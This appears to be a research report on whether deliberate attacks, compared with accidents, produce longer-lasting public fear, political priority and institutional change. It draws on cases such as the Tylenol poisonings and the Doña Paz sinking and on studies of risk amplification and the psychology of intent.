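# Deliberate attacks and accidents as causes of lasting public concern about a risk

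## Attacks, accidents and what counts as lasting concern

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol, a common painkiller, that somebody had laced with cyanide. The US Food and Drug Administration then required tamper-proof seals on over-the-counter drugs, according to Time. Five years later, the ferry Doña Paz collided with an oil tanker in the Philippines, killing at least 3,389 people by an official estimate, yet after a year some officials thought little had changed, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Philippine Sea Disasters Haunt Travelers*.

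One possible explanation is that the Tylenol deaths were deliberate and the ferry sinking was an accident. Testing this requires defining "attack", "accident" and "concern" carefully, because each term has several meanings.

### Attacks and accidents

A deliberate attack is an event in which a person or group meant to cause harm. An accident is a harmful event that nobody intended, even if somebody was negligent. The distinction depends only on intent, not on the number of deaths or the motive, so a poisoner with no political aim still counts as an attacker.

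This makes "attack" a wider term than "terrorism". The Global Terrorism Database, maintained by the START research consortium at the University of Maryland, includes only intentional violence, or the threat of it, by non-state actors, and START applies further criteria. The database would exclude a government's sabotage of a foreign power grid, even though that is a deliberate attack.

Negligence is the most common case that is hard to classify as an attack or an accident. The Doña Paz was licensed to carry 1,518 passengers and probably carried almost three times as many people, according to Guinness World Records' *Deadliest maritime disaster (peacetime)*. When the Philippine coast guard later tested crews on several ships for basic competence, about three quarters of them failed. People knowingly broke rules, but none of them wanted a collision, so the sinking was an accident, though one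 for which the public could blame somebody. A fair test of the effect of intent therefore has to compare attacks with accidents in which somebody was at fault. Otherwise researchers will mistake anger at wrongdoing in general for a reaction to intent.

Sabotage by insiders is harder to classify. An employee who wrecks the plant where he works has carried out a deliberate attack, but he also belongs to the organisation that was supposed to keep the plant safe. People may blame him, as the company will usually have reasons to prefer, or they may blame the company for hiring and supervising him badly.

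When the cause of an event is unknown or disputed, it helps to separate doubt about who did it from doubt about whether anyone did it deliberately. Smithsonian Magazine's *The 1982 Tylenol Terror Shattered American Consumer Innocence* notes that nobody knows for sure who poisoned the Tylenol. Yet cyanide in a painkiller left little doubt about intent. The case lacks attribution, the public identification of who carried out an attack. After a factory fire or a disease outbreak, intent itself can remain in doubt for years.

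START's analysts face a similar problem and keep doubtful incidents in the database, marked "Doubt Terrorism Proper". START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) explains that they also wait before recording an attack, because early reports sometimes name the wrong assailants. But the public reacts to what it believes at the time, and a later finding that a supposed attack was an accident may come too late to change that reaction. It therefore makes sense to classify an event by the best later finding and to note separately what the public first believed.

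### Focusing events

A focusing event is an event that draws public and political attention to a problem. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland later defined it in a way that researchers could measure. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out Birkland's definition: the event is sudden and relatively rare, it does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, the harm falls on a definable area or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract.

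This definition does not mention intent. Birkland developed the theory from the earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents that he analyses in *After Disaster*. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), which draws on natural disasters and industrial accidents, he reports that most such events change the dominant issues on the agenda of their policy field, so an accident can have this effect without an attacker.

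However, a risk can reach the political agenda without any change in the law. In the research that DeLeo and colleagues review, many disasters set off little political mobilisation, and a single event seldom opens an opportunity for new policy; experience of the same problem has to accumulate. School shootings, which are deliberate attacks, regularly capture political attention but do not often lead to policy change, partly because rival groups fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem to crowd out the others. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, an accident, overcame a lengthy deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. These examples contradict a simple rule that attacks change laws and accidents do not, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that intent makes change more likely when other things are equal.

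### Fear, priority and institutions

Lasting concern means worry, political priority or institutional change that is still measurably above its pre-event level a year or more later. The three are measured differently and often diverge.

Surveys measure personal fear by asking people about their own risk. The longest American series on terrorism comes from the polling company Gallup, which asks how worried people are that they or a family member will become a victim. In Gallup's *Terrorism*, a compilation of its polls, 24% were very or somewhat worried in April 2000, 59% in early October 2001 and 36% in August 2021. Whether fear was still raised after twenty years depends on which earlier polls are used for comparison. The 2021 figure is higher than the one from April 2000, but it is within the range of 32% to 39% that Gallup found in three polls from 1996 to 1998, and below the 42% it found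 in April 1995, just after the Oklahoma City bombing.

Questions about behaviour offer a partial check. A few days after the September 11 attacks, 43% of Americans said the attacks had made them less willing to fly, and 26% said so in 2021. These answers measure stated willingness rather than tickets bought, and for years the wording of the question itself reminded people of the attacks.

Political priority means what people want government to deal with. The standard question, quoted in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011), is "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" According to Gallup's *Fewer Americans Say Terrorism Top Problem*, terrorism usually drew less than 0.5% of answers before September 2001 and 46% a month after the attacks. Its share later settled near 1%, but spiked again when new threats appeared.

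That fall may overstate how much concern declined. Yeager and colleagues found that a different version of the question brought out more concern about global warming and the environment than the standard one. Using British data, Jennings and Wlezien compared the standard question with a variant about the most important "issue" and concluded that answers to both mostly reflect how bad a problem looks at the moment. People can still think terrorism matters but name the economy in a recession. Unprompted mentions of terrorism were near 1% in the years around February 2013, but when Gallup asked about international terrorism by name that month, 81% rated it critical.

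Researchers also measure how much priority politicians and journalists give a risk. In a study of disease outbreaks, DeLeo and colleagues counted entries in the Congressional Record and stories in the New York Times for each quarter from 1995 to 2020. Such counts avoid the effects of survey wording, but they measure how much people talk about a subject and give little indication of what they want done.

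Laws and agencies leave the clearest trace, in statutes, budgets and rules that remain in force, but they can outlast the interest that produced them. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described a cycle in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, learns what a solution would cost and then loses interest. He wrote that the institutions and programmes governments create while interest is high "almost always persist" and often go on having some effect. Counting new laws can also mislead because, as DeLeo and colleagues point out, many of them only send more money to existing bodies. A statute proves that legislators acted, but it takes separate evidence to show that they learned anything from the event or made a repetition less likely.

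Forms of public concern can differ widely in strength years after an attack. In June 2009, nearly eight years after the September 11 attacks, 36% of Americans were worried about becoming victims of terrorism, 1% named it as the country's most important problem, and 83% thought that the security measures introduced after the attacks were still needed, according to Gallup's *Americans’ Worry About Terrorism Nears 5-Year Low* (2009). Concern would therefore seem to have vanished if judged only by national priorities, but not to have declined at all if judged only by airport security.

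### What people come to fear

Duration is only half of the matter. The object of concern is what people come to fear or want controlled, and it can be any of the following:

- **The attacker.** In December 2015, after the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, 16% of Americans named terrorism as the most important problem and 7% named guns, in a Gallup poll that The Washington Times (2015) reported. Gunmen had carried out both attacks, yet more people named the attackers' cause than their weapons.
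- **The instrument**, meaning the weapon, material, product or technology through which the harm was done. After the Tylenol deaths regulators changed the packaging of medicines, whoever the poisoner was.
- **The custodian**, meaning the company, laboratory or agency that made, supplied or was supposed to secure the instrument. The Doña Paz disaster led to a class suit for negligence against the charterer of the tanker, which was still unresolved a quarter of a century later, as *Doña Paz victims waiting for justice 25 years after* reports. The ferry's owner changed its name in 2010 to escape its bad reputation.

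One event can raise concern about several things. In the Tylenol case, Congress scrutinised the FDA as well as the packaging, according to HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves* (2020). An accident has no attacker, so any concern it causes can only be about the instrument, the custodian or the general hazard, such as the sea. An attack adds a culprit, who may draw most of the fear and political effort. Intent could therefore increase total concern while reducing the share directed at the technology.

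### The claim in four premises

People who expect a deliberate attack to bring lasting controls on a technology are relying on four premises:

1. Intent raises alarm: people are more alarmed by a harm that somebody meant than by an equal harm that nobody meant.
2. The alarm lasts longer than the alarm after a comparable accident.
3. Lasting alarm produces institutional change.
4. The concern attaches to the instrument and not only to the attacker.

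The usual argument for the first premise is that an attack has more signal value than an accident, meaning that people take it as stronger evidence that more or worse harm is coming. The attacker may try again, and others may copy the attack. That would also give people a reason to stay alarmed longer, at least until they believe the threat has gone.

Institutional change may not require lasting alarm. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, report that organisational activity peaks during or immediately after the period of greatest public concern. DeLeo and colleagues likewise describe the opportunity for new policy as fairly short. If so, a brief and intense alarm may be enough to create an agency that survives after the alarm fades. Long-lasting fear might still help to protect the agency's budget.

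The fourth premise can fail while the other three hold. Suppose a group drives a hired lorry into a crowd. The public might be more frightened than after a road accident with the same number of deaths, and stay frightened for years. The government might respond with new police powers and a larger intelligence service, but no new rules on hiring lorries. The alarm, its duration and the institutional change would then all concern the attackers. The same could happen with an aircraft, a pathogen or an AI system, so even strong evidence that attacks frighten people does not show what they will want controlled.

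### Why the comparison is hard

The attacks that people remember are a tiny and unrepresentative sample. START's codebook describes more than 200,000 recorded attacks since 1970, and most readers could name perhaps a dozen. Those dozen are famous largely because they had large effects, so a list of famous attacks will always make it seem that attacks have large effects. A list of famous accidents is biased in the same way. Well-known cases can show how an event led to a law and whom or what the law targeted, but not how often attacks of a given size have such results.

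A complete list of events would help, but even START's list is incomplete. It omits any attack that no highly reliable independent source documents, and changes in how staff collected the data have affected its figures. It also excludes accidents by design, so comparing attacks with accidents requires a second list, compiled under different rules.

The Doña Paz sinking was hundreds of times deadlier than the Tylenol poisonings, though its exact toll is uncertain. Guinness World Records gives 4,385, about a thousand more than the official 1988 estimate. The sinking also happened in a much poorer country, and the remedy was far more expensive. Some forms of tamper-resistant packaging already existed in 1982, and both the drug industry and Congress wanted to restore confidence. Philippine officials had some 10,000 registered ships and considered a fifth of them obsolete. Intent may explain part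 of the contrast, but the cost of the remedy could also explain much of it.

Attacks also tend to come in series. Time reported that the authorities counted 270 incidents of product tampering in the month after the Tylenol deaths. In its commentary on the 2015 poll, Gallup noted that mentions of terrorism had usually fallen quickly after a major incident, and that two attacks in short succession had left Americans on edge. High concern a year after an attack may therefore reflect later attacks more than memory of the original one. Accidents can recur too. Philippine shipping authorities ordered a thorough check of equipment and crew training only after another ferry, the Doña Marilyn, sank ten months after the Doña Paz. To measure how long concern lasts after a single event, a researcher has to date each later event and check whether concern fell in the quiet periods between them.

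## What an event tells people about future danger

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues developed the idea of signal value in the 1980s while studying how people judge the risks of technologies. At first, the idea had little to do with intent.

An accident that does little direct harm can have immense consequences if it makes later accidents seem more likely or more serious. In a 1984 article on modelling the impact of fatal accidents, Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued that the impact depends heavily on what an accident leads people to expect, so no formula based only on the number of deaths would work. Analysts at the time often used such formulas. A common one made the social impact of losing N lives at once proportional to N raised to some power. If the power is greater than 1, a single accident that kills 100 people counts as worse than 100 accidents that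 kill one person each.

According to *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), a train wreck that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people are familiar with railways and think they understand them. But a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory may cause great concern if people conclude that nobody understands or controls the risk.

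An accident can therefore have a high signal value. Kasperson and colleagues list five events that could have a high signal value, including a leak from a hazardous waste site and the resignation of regulators on grounds of conscience. None involves an attacker. Four of the five are alarming because they suggest that managers or experts are hiding the risk, have lost control of it, do not understand it or do not care who gets hurt. In this report's terms, these are judgements about the custodian.

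### From the event to its wider effects

Signal value is part of a larger theory, the social amplification of risk, which describes how media, institutions and conversation strengthen or weaken the response to an event.

Few people experience a disaster directly, so most learn about it from scientists, public agencies, journalists, activists, friends or workmates. Kasperson and colleagues call these "amplification stations", because each passes on only some of what it receives and adds its own emphasis. Alarm tends to grow when there is a lot of information, experts disagree in public, the presentation is dramatic, or the subject evokes powerful images such as mushroom clouds.

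People then interpret what they have heard using mental short cuts, their own values and cues from the groups they belong to, and they use the event to judge future danger. They may also stigmatise a place or product. Some change their behaviour, for example by avoiding the product or joining a campaign, and politicians and regulators come under pressure to act.

The secondary effects include lost sales, higher insurance costs, new regulation and distrust of other technologies. People react to these effects in turn, so the consequences can reach firms that had no part in the original event. For example, Switzerland ordered 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese burned because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it.

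The same process can also weaken the public's response to a risk. Kasperson and colleagues cite indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as serious hazards that drew relatively little public interest in the 1980s.

### Competence and casualties

Burns, Slovic and colleagues (1993), in *Incorporating Structural Models Into Research on the Social Amplification of Risk*, tested parts of the theory on 108 events, almost all in North America between 1976 and 1987. Students at the University of Oregon read a very short news item about each event, then rated how far it implied that managers were handling such risks badly, how much future danger it implied for other people, how worried they were, and how willing they would be to act. Three experts rated the physical consequences, a panel of twelve judged the political and economic impact, and the amount of coverage came from a news database.

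The researchers then fitted a structural model, a set of linked equations that estimates how strongly each factor affects the others. Three factors explained 71% of the variation in public response:

- the scale of the event, meaning the number of people and the area exposed to harm (coefficient 0.44)
- perceived managerial incompetence (0.42)
- perceived future risk (0.24).

A coefficient of 0.44 means that an event one standard deviation above average in scale tends to be 0.44 standard deviations above average in public response, with the other factors held constant. The number of casualties had no significant direct effect, and its correlation with worry was −0.04, compared with 0.56 for managerial incompetence and 0.64 for future risk. On a scale from 0 to 8, students rated their willingness to act at 1.15 after reading about a road collision that killed five people, and at 5.08 after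 reading about a cancer-causing pesticide in flour and pancake mix.

When Burns and colleagues repeated the study with new students and a new panel, incompetence had a coefficient of 0.60 and scale only 0.13. The importance of perceived competence is therefore better established than the ranking of the three factors. The same students rated both the events and their own reactions, so students upset by a story may have given high ratings to both. They also reported what they intended to do, which may differ from what they would do.

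The model has no variable for intent, and the researchers chose their events from a hazard classification that has no category for attacks. They do discuss the Tylenol poisonings, as a case where few people died but many felt exposed. One estimate they cite put the loss to shareholders of Johnson & Johnson, the parent company of Tylenol's maker, at $2.11 billion. Other makers of over-the-counter drugs lost about $4.06 billion, although nobody had poisoned their products.

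These findings do not settle how intent affects the public response. An attack may suggest that a great many people are in danger, which would increase the response. But if people decide that no manager could have prevented it, one of the strongest influences in the model would be weak or absent. An accident caused by gross negligence could then alarm people more than an attack of the same size.

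### When an attacker adds to the signal

An attacker can strike again, inspire imitators, or adapt to new precautions. If manufacturers start sealing bottles, for example, a poisoner can move on to another product. After an accident, engineers may find and replace the faulty part without anyone trying to get around the repair. Until somebody identifies the attacker, a few weeks without an attack offer limited reassurance, because nobody knows whether he has stopped or is preparing another.

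By the same reasoning, some attacks should signal little future danger. If the police catch a man who acted alone, he is unlikely to repeat the attack, whereas a design fault remains in every plant that shares the design. A private motive, such as a grudge against an employer, also gives most people less reason to think they could be the next target. Other people could still copy either kind of attack.

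The 2001 anthrax letters provide some support. *The Diffusion of Fear* (Burns and Slovic, 2008) reports that fear declined after institutions told the public that international terrorists were not responsible and that the postal service was screening mail. Both reassurances came at the same time, so the effect of ruling out international terrorists alone is unknown. Demands for better preparation against biological attacks continued after fear had declined.

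An accident can also make an attack more likely. Kasperson and colleagues suggest that a mishap at a waste facility might lead opponents or a disgruntled worker to repeat it through sabotage. The accident would then signal both a technical weakness and an opportunity to exploit it.

### Simulating an anthrax release, a bomb and an explosion

Burns and Slovic used a computer simulation to estimate how fear might spread after two attacks (an anthrax release and a bomb) and an accidental propane tank explosion at a theme park near a Californian city of one million adults. Each event endangers 1,000 people and kills 500 of them. Some of the simulation's inputs came from a survey about the same scenarios.

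Everybody in the city starts with an ordinary level of concern. The event leads to an investigation, and television coverage of it makes people aware of the danger. As perceived risk rises, news and conversation influence people more, moving them first into a "concerned" group and then into a "fearful" one. Meanwhile, reassurance from community organisations moves some people back from fearful to concerned.

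| Event | Risk signal (0 to 1) | Length of investigation | Share of adults fearful after two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax release | 1 | 60 days | 44% |
| Bomb | 0.8 | 30 days | 24% |
| Propane explosion | 0.3 | 10 days | 20% |

More than 85% of adults are fearful within days of the anthrax release. Fear peaks at about the same level after the bomb, but the propane explosion causes much less fear overall.

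It would be a mistake to treat this ranking as evidence that attacks frighten people more than accidents, because Burns and Slovic largely built it into the model. The intensity of the investigation, on a scale from 0 to 100, increases each day by

(0.1 × C + 0.85 × S + 0.05 × F) × R / D

where C is the impact of casualties, S is the risk signal and F is the impact of fear, each between 0 and 1. R is the share of investigative resources not yet in use and D is a delay that grows with time. C reaches its maximum of 1 at 100 deaths, so it soon has the same value in all three events. With fear left out, the sum in brackets is then 0.95 for anthrax, 0.78 for the bomb and 0.355 for propane. An anthrax release that killed nobody would still score 0.85, more than twice as much as a propane explosion that killed 500.

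The length of the investigation adds to the difference. Each day the investigation loses a fraction of its intensity equal to one divided by its length in days, which is a sixtieth for anthrax and a tenth for propane. Burns and Slovic based the risk signals on survey results and conversations with first responders. They judged that an anthrax investigation would take at least 60 days and set the other lengths relative to that.

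The gaps between the events are more informative than their ranking. After two months the bomb and the propane explosion differ by only four percentage points, even though one is an attack and the other an accident. The anthrax release and the bomb are both attacks, yet they differ by twenty points, which Burns and Slovic attribute largely to the length of the investigation. In the model, an unresolved investigation may therefore prolong fear more than intent does. The simulation cannot test this, because the event with the higher signal always has the longer investigation. A useful further test would give the bomb and the propane explosion investigations of equal length. Real investigations also do not always follow the model's pattern. Police may arrest a bomber within a day, while the cause of an explosion can remain in dispute for years.

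The speed of reassurance makes an even larger difference. The figures in the table are based on an average delay of three days before community support takes effect. With a one-day delay, 20% of adults are fearful two months after the anthrax release, the same share as after the propane explosion with a three-day delay. With a five-day delay, 62% are fearful two months after the anthrax release.

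Some of the apparent lasting fear in Burns and Slovic's simulation also comes from its assumptions. They set the community's target for the fearful share of the population at 10%, so reassurance moves that share towards 10% rather than zero. They also assumed that perceived risk rises within hours but takes days to fall. The simulation covers only six months, which is too short to show lasting concern as defined here.

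Burns and Slovic compared one simulated result with real data. Two months after the September 11 attacks, 21% of respondents in a national survey described themselves as very afraid and 23% as somewhat afraid. The total, 44%, is the same as the figure for the simulated anthrax release. Burns and Slovic warn that the survey and the model may not measure fear in the same way. The survey also followed a different attack and covered a whole country rather than a city, and the comparison does not test the figures for the bomb or the propane explosion.

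The propane explosion is a familiar kind of accident for which nobody is obviously to blame. Burns and Slovic note that an accident involving negligence might cause extensive outrage. They did not simulate one, although it would be a fairer comparison for measuring the effect of intent.

### Explanation and prediction

Kasperson and colleagues wrote in 1988 that it remained to be seen whether their framework could lead to a theory that predicts public responses. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, report that some critics still consider it untestable and think it can, at most, explain certain risks after the fact. This objection has force for signal value, because if the only evidence that an event had a high signal value is that people reacted strongly, the signal value cannot explain the reaction. Defenders reply that a framework can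 be useful without making predictions, because it organises data on perceptions and behaviour and helps institutions communicate better. That defence is reasonable, but it does not help anyone who wants to know in advance whether an attack will cause lasting concern.

HSE's *The impact of social amplification of risk on risk communication* (2001), a report for the British safety regulator, concluded that the social amplification of risk framework does not fully capture the complexity of risk issues in the UK. Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, question the framework's normative approach to public trust and risk perception. They argue for a more positive view of trust than the common complaint that the digital information environment has destroyed it.

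Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) repeat the complaint in *Media amplification under the floodlight* that researchers lack clear criteria for deciding whether amplification has taken place. They propose a statistical test and apply it to 271,854 articles about risk that 17 American news outlets published between 2000 and 2021. To count as a signal event, a story must produce at least two days of unusually heavy coverage within 30 days, with at least 15 articles on each of those days.

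Fourteen events passed the test, and coverage of them lasted 40 days on average, with a range from 2 to 169. They include the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx, Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear disaster. None of the fourteen is a terrorist attack, but Bryce and colleagues also identify two much larger cascades, Covid-19 and the "War on Terror" that followed September 11, in which a series of connected events kept coverage high. Coverage of air safety grew by 290% after the September 11 attacks, and news about geopolitical risk grew by 126% between 2000 and 2003. The "War on Terror" cascade included the Iraq war, so it does not measure how long the attacks alone would have held attention. Because the test identifies events by the coverage they received, it cannot be used to predict which events will attract coverage.

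An earlier study of genetically modified food comes closer to testing a prediction. As *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* recounts, Frewer, Miles and Marsh found that perceived risk rose when worrying but unpublished research attracted media attention, and appeared to fall again as coverage declined, as the framework would predict. Perceived benefits also fell, but stayed low for at least a year. Public attitudes to a technology can therefore change for a long time without an attack, and a survey that measured only perceived risk would have missed this change.

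*Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), a study of a measles outbreak in Bangladesh, finds that the share of headlines that amplified the risk rose from 44% in March to 84% in June. Negative coverage followed the cumulative number of deaths rather than the number of new cases, which peaked in mid-May and then fell. This is consistent with the finding of Burns and colleagues that casualties have little direct influence on public response, because headlines reflect media behaviour, on which casualties did have a moderate effect in the 1993 model. A cumulative death toll also never falls, so it will correlate with almost anything else that increased over the same months.

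## Whether intent makes people more afraid

Ideally, a researcher would describe the same harmful event to two groups and tell only one group that someone caused it on purpose. Psychologists have done this with events such as a pay cut and a water shortage. In studies of terrorism, other things usually change along with intent, so the extra fear after an attack can have several causes.

### Disasters at a theme park

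Burns and Slovic based some of the inputs to their simulation on a survey about imaginary disasters at a theme park. According to Rosoff and John (2009), in *Risk Perception*, 121 business undergraduates at California State University San Marcos took part. Each student read 16 scenarios, which combined four factors:

- **Domain:** terrorism or something else.
- **Mechanism:** an explosion or the release of an infectious disease.
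- **Motive:** terrorists wanted either to free prisoners or only to spread fear, while the other events were either intentional crimes or unintentional.
- **Victims:** government officials or tourists.

Burns and Slovic randomly assigned the students to six groups of about 20. The number of deaths they read about (0, 15 or 495) varied by group, as did whether the terrorists killed themselves and whether negligence played a part in the other events.

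The students rated from 1 to 9 how at risk they would feel, how well they could protect themselves, and how much they trusted the authorities to reduce the danger. They also said which public places they would avoid, with answers ranging from none to almost all, including their workplace.

Terrorism and the mechanism influenced the answers most, followed by suicide or negligence, and then by motive and the type of victim. The number of deaths made little difference once the other factors were taken into account. Slovic (2016), in *Psychological Perspectives on Terrorism, National Security, and Human rights*, adds that students felt more at risk after terrorism, worried more about their safety through the day and felt a greater need to leave the area.

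However, the effect of terrorism in this survey does not isolate the effect of intent, because the comparison group included intentional crimes. The motive factor, which had less influence than terrorism, included the contrast between a crime and an unintended event. But it also covered the two terrorist motives, so its rank does not isolate intent either.

The terrorist scenarios gave readers other reasons for fear. In one, an international group claims responsibility for a bomb and promises "to strike fear in the hearts of all Americans". Some of the additional fear may therefore come from readers taking the attack as a sign of an organised, continuing threat, which a lone criminal would pose to a lesser degree.

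Terrorism also lowered trust in first responders but raised trust in government officials, which could protect a custodian from criticism after an attack. But the question covered only trust to reduce the danger quickly, not who was to blame for letting the event happen.

The design may have understated the effect of the death toll, because each student could compare terrorism with other events, and explosions with disease, but saw only one number of deaths. The sample is also narrow, and students who read hypothetical news can only guess how they would feel. Slovic describes the work in his slides as a pilot study. It did not measure how long any fear would last.

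### A dirty bomb and an earthquake

In *RDD Attack on Los Angeles*, Burns used a nationwide panel instead of students. The respondents read about two disasters in or near Los Angeles. In one, terrorists attack the financial district with a dirty bomb (a conventional explosive mixed with radioactive material), killing 180 people. In the other, a magnitude 6.5 earthquake kills 195. In both cases, the authorities declare the affected area safe after 30 days.

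The dirty bomb caused much more concern, and it made people more reluctant to visit the city or do business there. Burns put the survey results for the bomb into an economic model of Los Angeles. For every dollar of output lost through deaths, injuries and interrupted business, the model estimated about 15 dollars of further losses because people bought less or demanded higher wages or higher returns on their investments. Burns does not give a similar ratio for the earthquake, so this ratio cannot show how much of the loss is due to intent.

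This comparison holds the number of deaths roughly constant, but both the intent and the means of harm differ. People were especially reluctant to buy products that might be contaminated, which suggests that radiation accounted for some of the difference. An accidental release of the same material would be a better comparison than an earthquake. The theme-park survey also suggests that the means of harm matters. Slovic reports that an anthrax attack made students feel more at risk than a terrorist bomb did, although both were deliberate.

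### More deaths, but not more fear

A higher death toll makes people rate an attack as more severe without necessarily making them more afraid. Baucum and John (2020), in *The Psychophysics of Terror Attack Casualty Counts*, asked 684 people recruited online to read a realistic account of a biological or radiological attack with a death toll between 20 and 50,000. Ratings of severity rose with the logarithm of the toll, so going from 20 to 200 deaths added about as much as going from 5,000 to 50,000. Fear and anger did not depend significantly on the toll. The results were similar for both weapons, and for deaths on the same day and deaths expected over several years.

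A non-significant result does not prove that the death toll has no effect on fear. Baucum and John's experiment also described only attacks, so it cannot show whether people respond differently to the toll of an accident. In Rosoff and John's national sample of 1,000 people, perceived risk followed estimates of an event's likelihood more closely than estimates of its death toll, for both terrorist and other events. The weak influence of deaths is therefore probably not limited to attacks.

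Fear can also vary widely when the attacker's intent stays the same. In another experiment that Rosoff and John describe, 120 students read about dirty-bomb attacks in which the surrounding public either stayed calm or panicked. The public's behaviour accounted for 31% of the variation in perceived personal risk that other factors did not explain, and 37% of the variation in worry. A government evacuation order had no detectable effect on perceived risk.

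### The same damage, done on purpose

Experiments on ordinary wrongdoing isolate the effect of intent better. Ames and Fiske (2013) report in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* that people judged identical harms to be greater when somebody had intended them. In one experiment, described in Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment reduced his employees' pay. Those told he had done it intentionally rated the harm 39% higher than those told it was an accident.

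In the second experiment, 55 people read about a man who had diverted a river and caused a water shortage. They briefly saw an itemised list of damage that added up to $2,862, then estimated the total. People who believed he had acted by accident estimated $2,753 on average, while those who believed he had acted on purpose estimated $5,120. Intent therefore made people overestimate the damage.

Ames and Fiske found that the effect persisted when they gave people an incentive to be accurate, and that the desire to blame somebody fully accounted for it in their statistical analysis. In *Intent to Harm*, a release from the Association for Psychological Science, they suggest that intended harms may attract more public money partly because people see the damage as larger.

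Professional experience with crime does not remove this bias. Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, compared 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal attorneys and 64 people without legal training. Participants read stories in which someone caused equivalent harm either deliberately or by accident, then rated the harm, the action and the punishment it deserved on scales from 1 to 9.

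The researchers measured the influence of intent with η², which runs from 0 to 1 and here gives the share of variation that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. Intent had a large influence on how severe the harm seemed to people (η² = 0.51) and a larger one on the punishment they wanted for the person responsible (η² = 0.87).

Judges and attorneys rated intended harm about as severely as everybody else, but rated accidental harm as less severe than others did, so the gap between the two ratings was wider among the legal experts. The harm was equivalent in both versions, so an unbiased person should have rated them the same. This counts against Baez and colleagues' conclusion that legal expertise reduces bias.

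In *When empathy leads to aggression*, the average punishment rating was 54.5 for deliberately harming a person, 37.1 for deliberate aggression against an object, and 21.4 for harming a person by accident. People therefore wanted a harsher penalty for attacking an object on purpose than for hurting somebody unintentionally.

These experiments provide good evidence that intent makes damage seem worse and wrongdoers seem to deserve more punishment. They provide little evidence about fear, because the participants judged harm that had already happened to other people, and most had no reason to think the chief executive or the man at the river would harm them next.

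### Trauma among people directly exposed

Researchers can study the effects of real events over a longer period by looking at post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Santiago, Ursano and colleagues (2013), in *A Systematic Review of PTSD Prevalence and Trajectories*, combined studies of 35 groups of people who had directly experienced a traumatic event. Fourteen groups had experienced assault, terrorism or war, which they classed as intentional. The other 21 had experienced events such as crashes, natural disasters, severe injuries and life-threatening illnesses.

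| Months after the event | Intentional: median with PTSD | Intentional: mean | Unintentional: median with PTSD | Unintentional: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 23.6% | 30.1% | 28.0% |
| 3 | 17.1% | 18.9% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| 6 | 19.0% | 18.3% | 12.9% | 14.4% |
| 12 | 23.3% | 23.1% | 14.0% | 14.8% |

The median prevalence of PTSD roughly doubled over the year after intentional trauma and fell by more than half after unintentional trauma. Santiago and colleagues prefer medians because a few studies had extreme results. But the mean for intentional trauma was almost the same at twelve months as at one month, so the evidence that PTSD did not decline is stronger than the evidence that it rose.

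Data on individuals also cast doubt on the rise. Five of the studies of intentional trauma assessed the same people in the first four to six weeks and again later. In the median study, only 1.3% of those exposed developed PTSD after the first assessment, which is hard to reconcile with a doubling in prevalence. The studies also measured PTSD at different times, so some of the apparent increase may come from comparing different groups of people at different points in the year.

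Intentional and unintentional traumas differ in more than intent. A war can continue for the whole year of a study, whereas a car crash is over in seconds, and soldiers differ from hospital patients in age, income and support. Santiago and colleagues cite an analysis of disasters that found PTSD in 26% of people after intentional disasters, 10% after technological ones and 16% after natural ones. The differences disappeared once the researchers controlled for conditions before the disaster and sample characteristics.

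Even a clear effect of intent on PTSD would be weak evidence of how intent affects the wider public. The review excluded people who had only learned about a trauma, and they make up nearly all of the population after a terrorist attack. People can also worry about terrorism or support new laws without having PTSD.

### Anger can reduce the sense of danger

Attacks cause anger as well as fear, and the two emotions can have opposite effects on how people judge risk. In November 2001, the psychologist Jennifer Lerner and her colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) reports that respondents used their televisions at home to estimate the probability of five terror-related events and three routine risks over the next year.

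The researchers also manipulated people's emotions. According to their account, reproduced in Schneier's *Security Perception* (2008), they first tested television coverage of the attacks to find some clips that caused mainly fear and others that caused mainly anger. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* reports that fear increased people's estimates of risk and their plans to take precautions, while anger reduced both. The same pattern appeared with the emotions people already felt. Men gave less pessimistic estimates than women, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80% of that gap.

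Angry people generally supported tougher policies on terrorism than fearful people did, according to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003). In a later radio interview on the South Dakota public broadcaster SDPB, Lerner said that angry people feel they will prevail or be the exception. Baruch Fischhoff, one of her co-authors, warned that angry people may also overestimate the chances that anti-terror programmes will succeed, Medical News Today (2005) reported.

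Psychologists explain the difference by the judgements that go with each emotion. Fear tends to come with uncertainty and a lack of control, which makes precautions attractive, while anger tends to come with a belief that somebody is responsible and that people can do something about the situation. Consistent with this, Small, Lerner and Fischhoff found in *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism* that people prompted to feel anger offered more causes for the September 11 attacks than people prompted to feel sadness.

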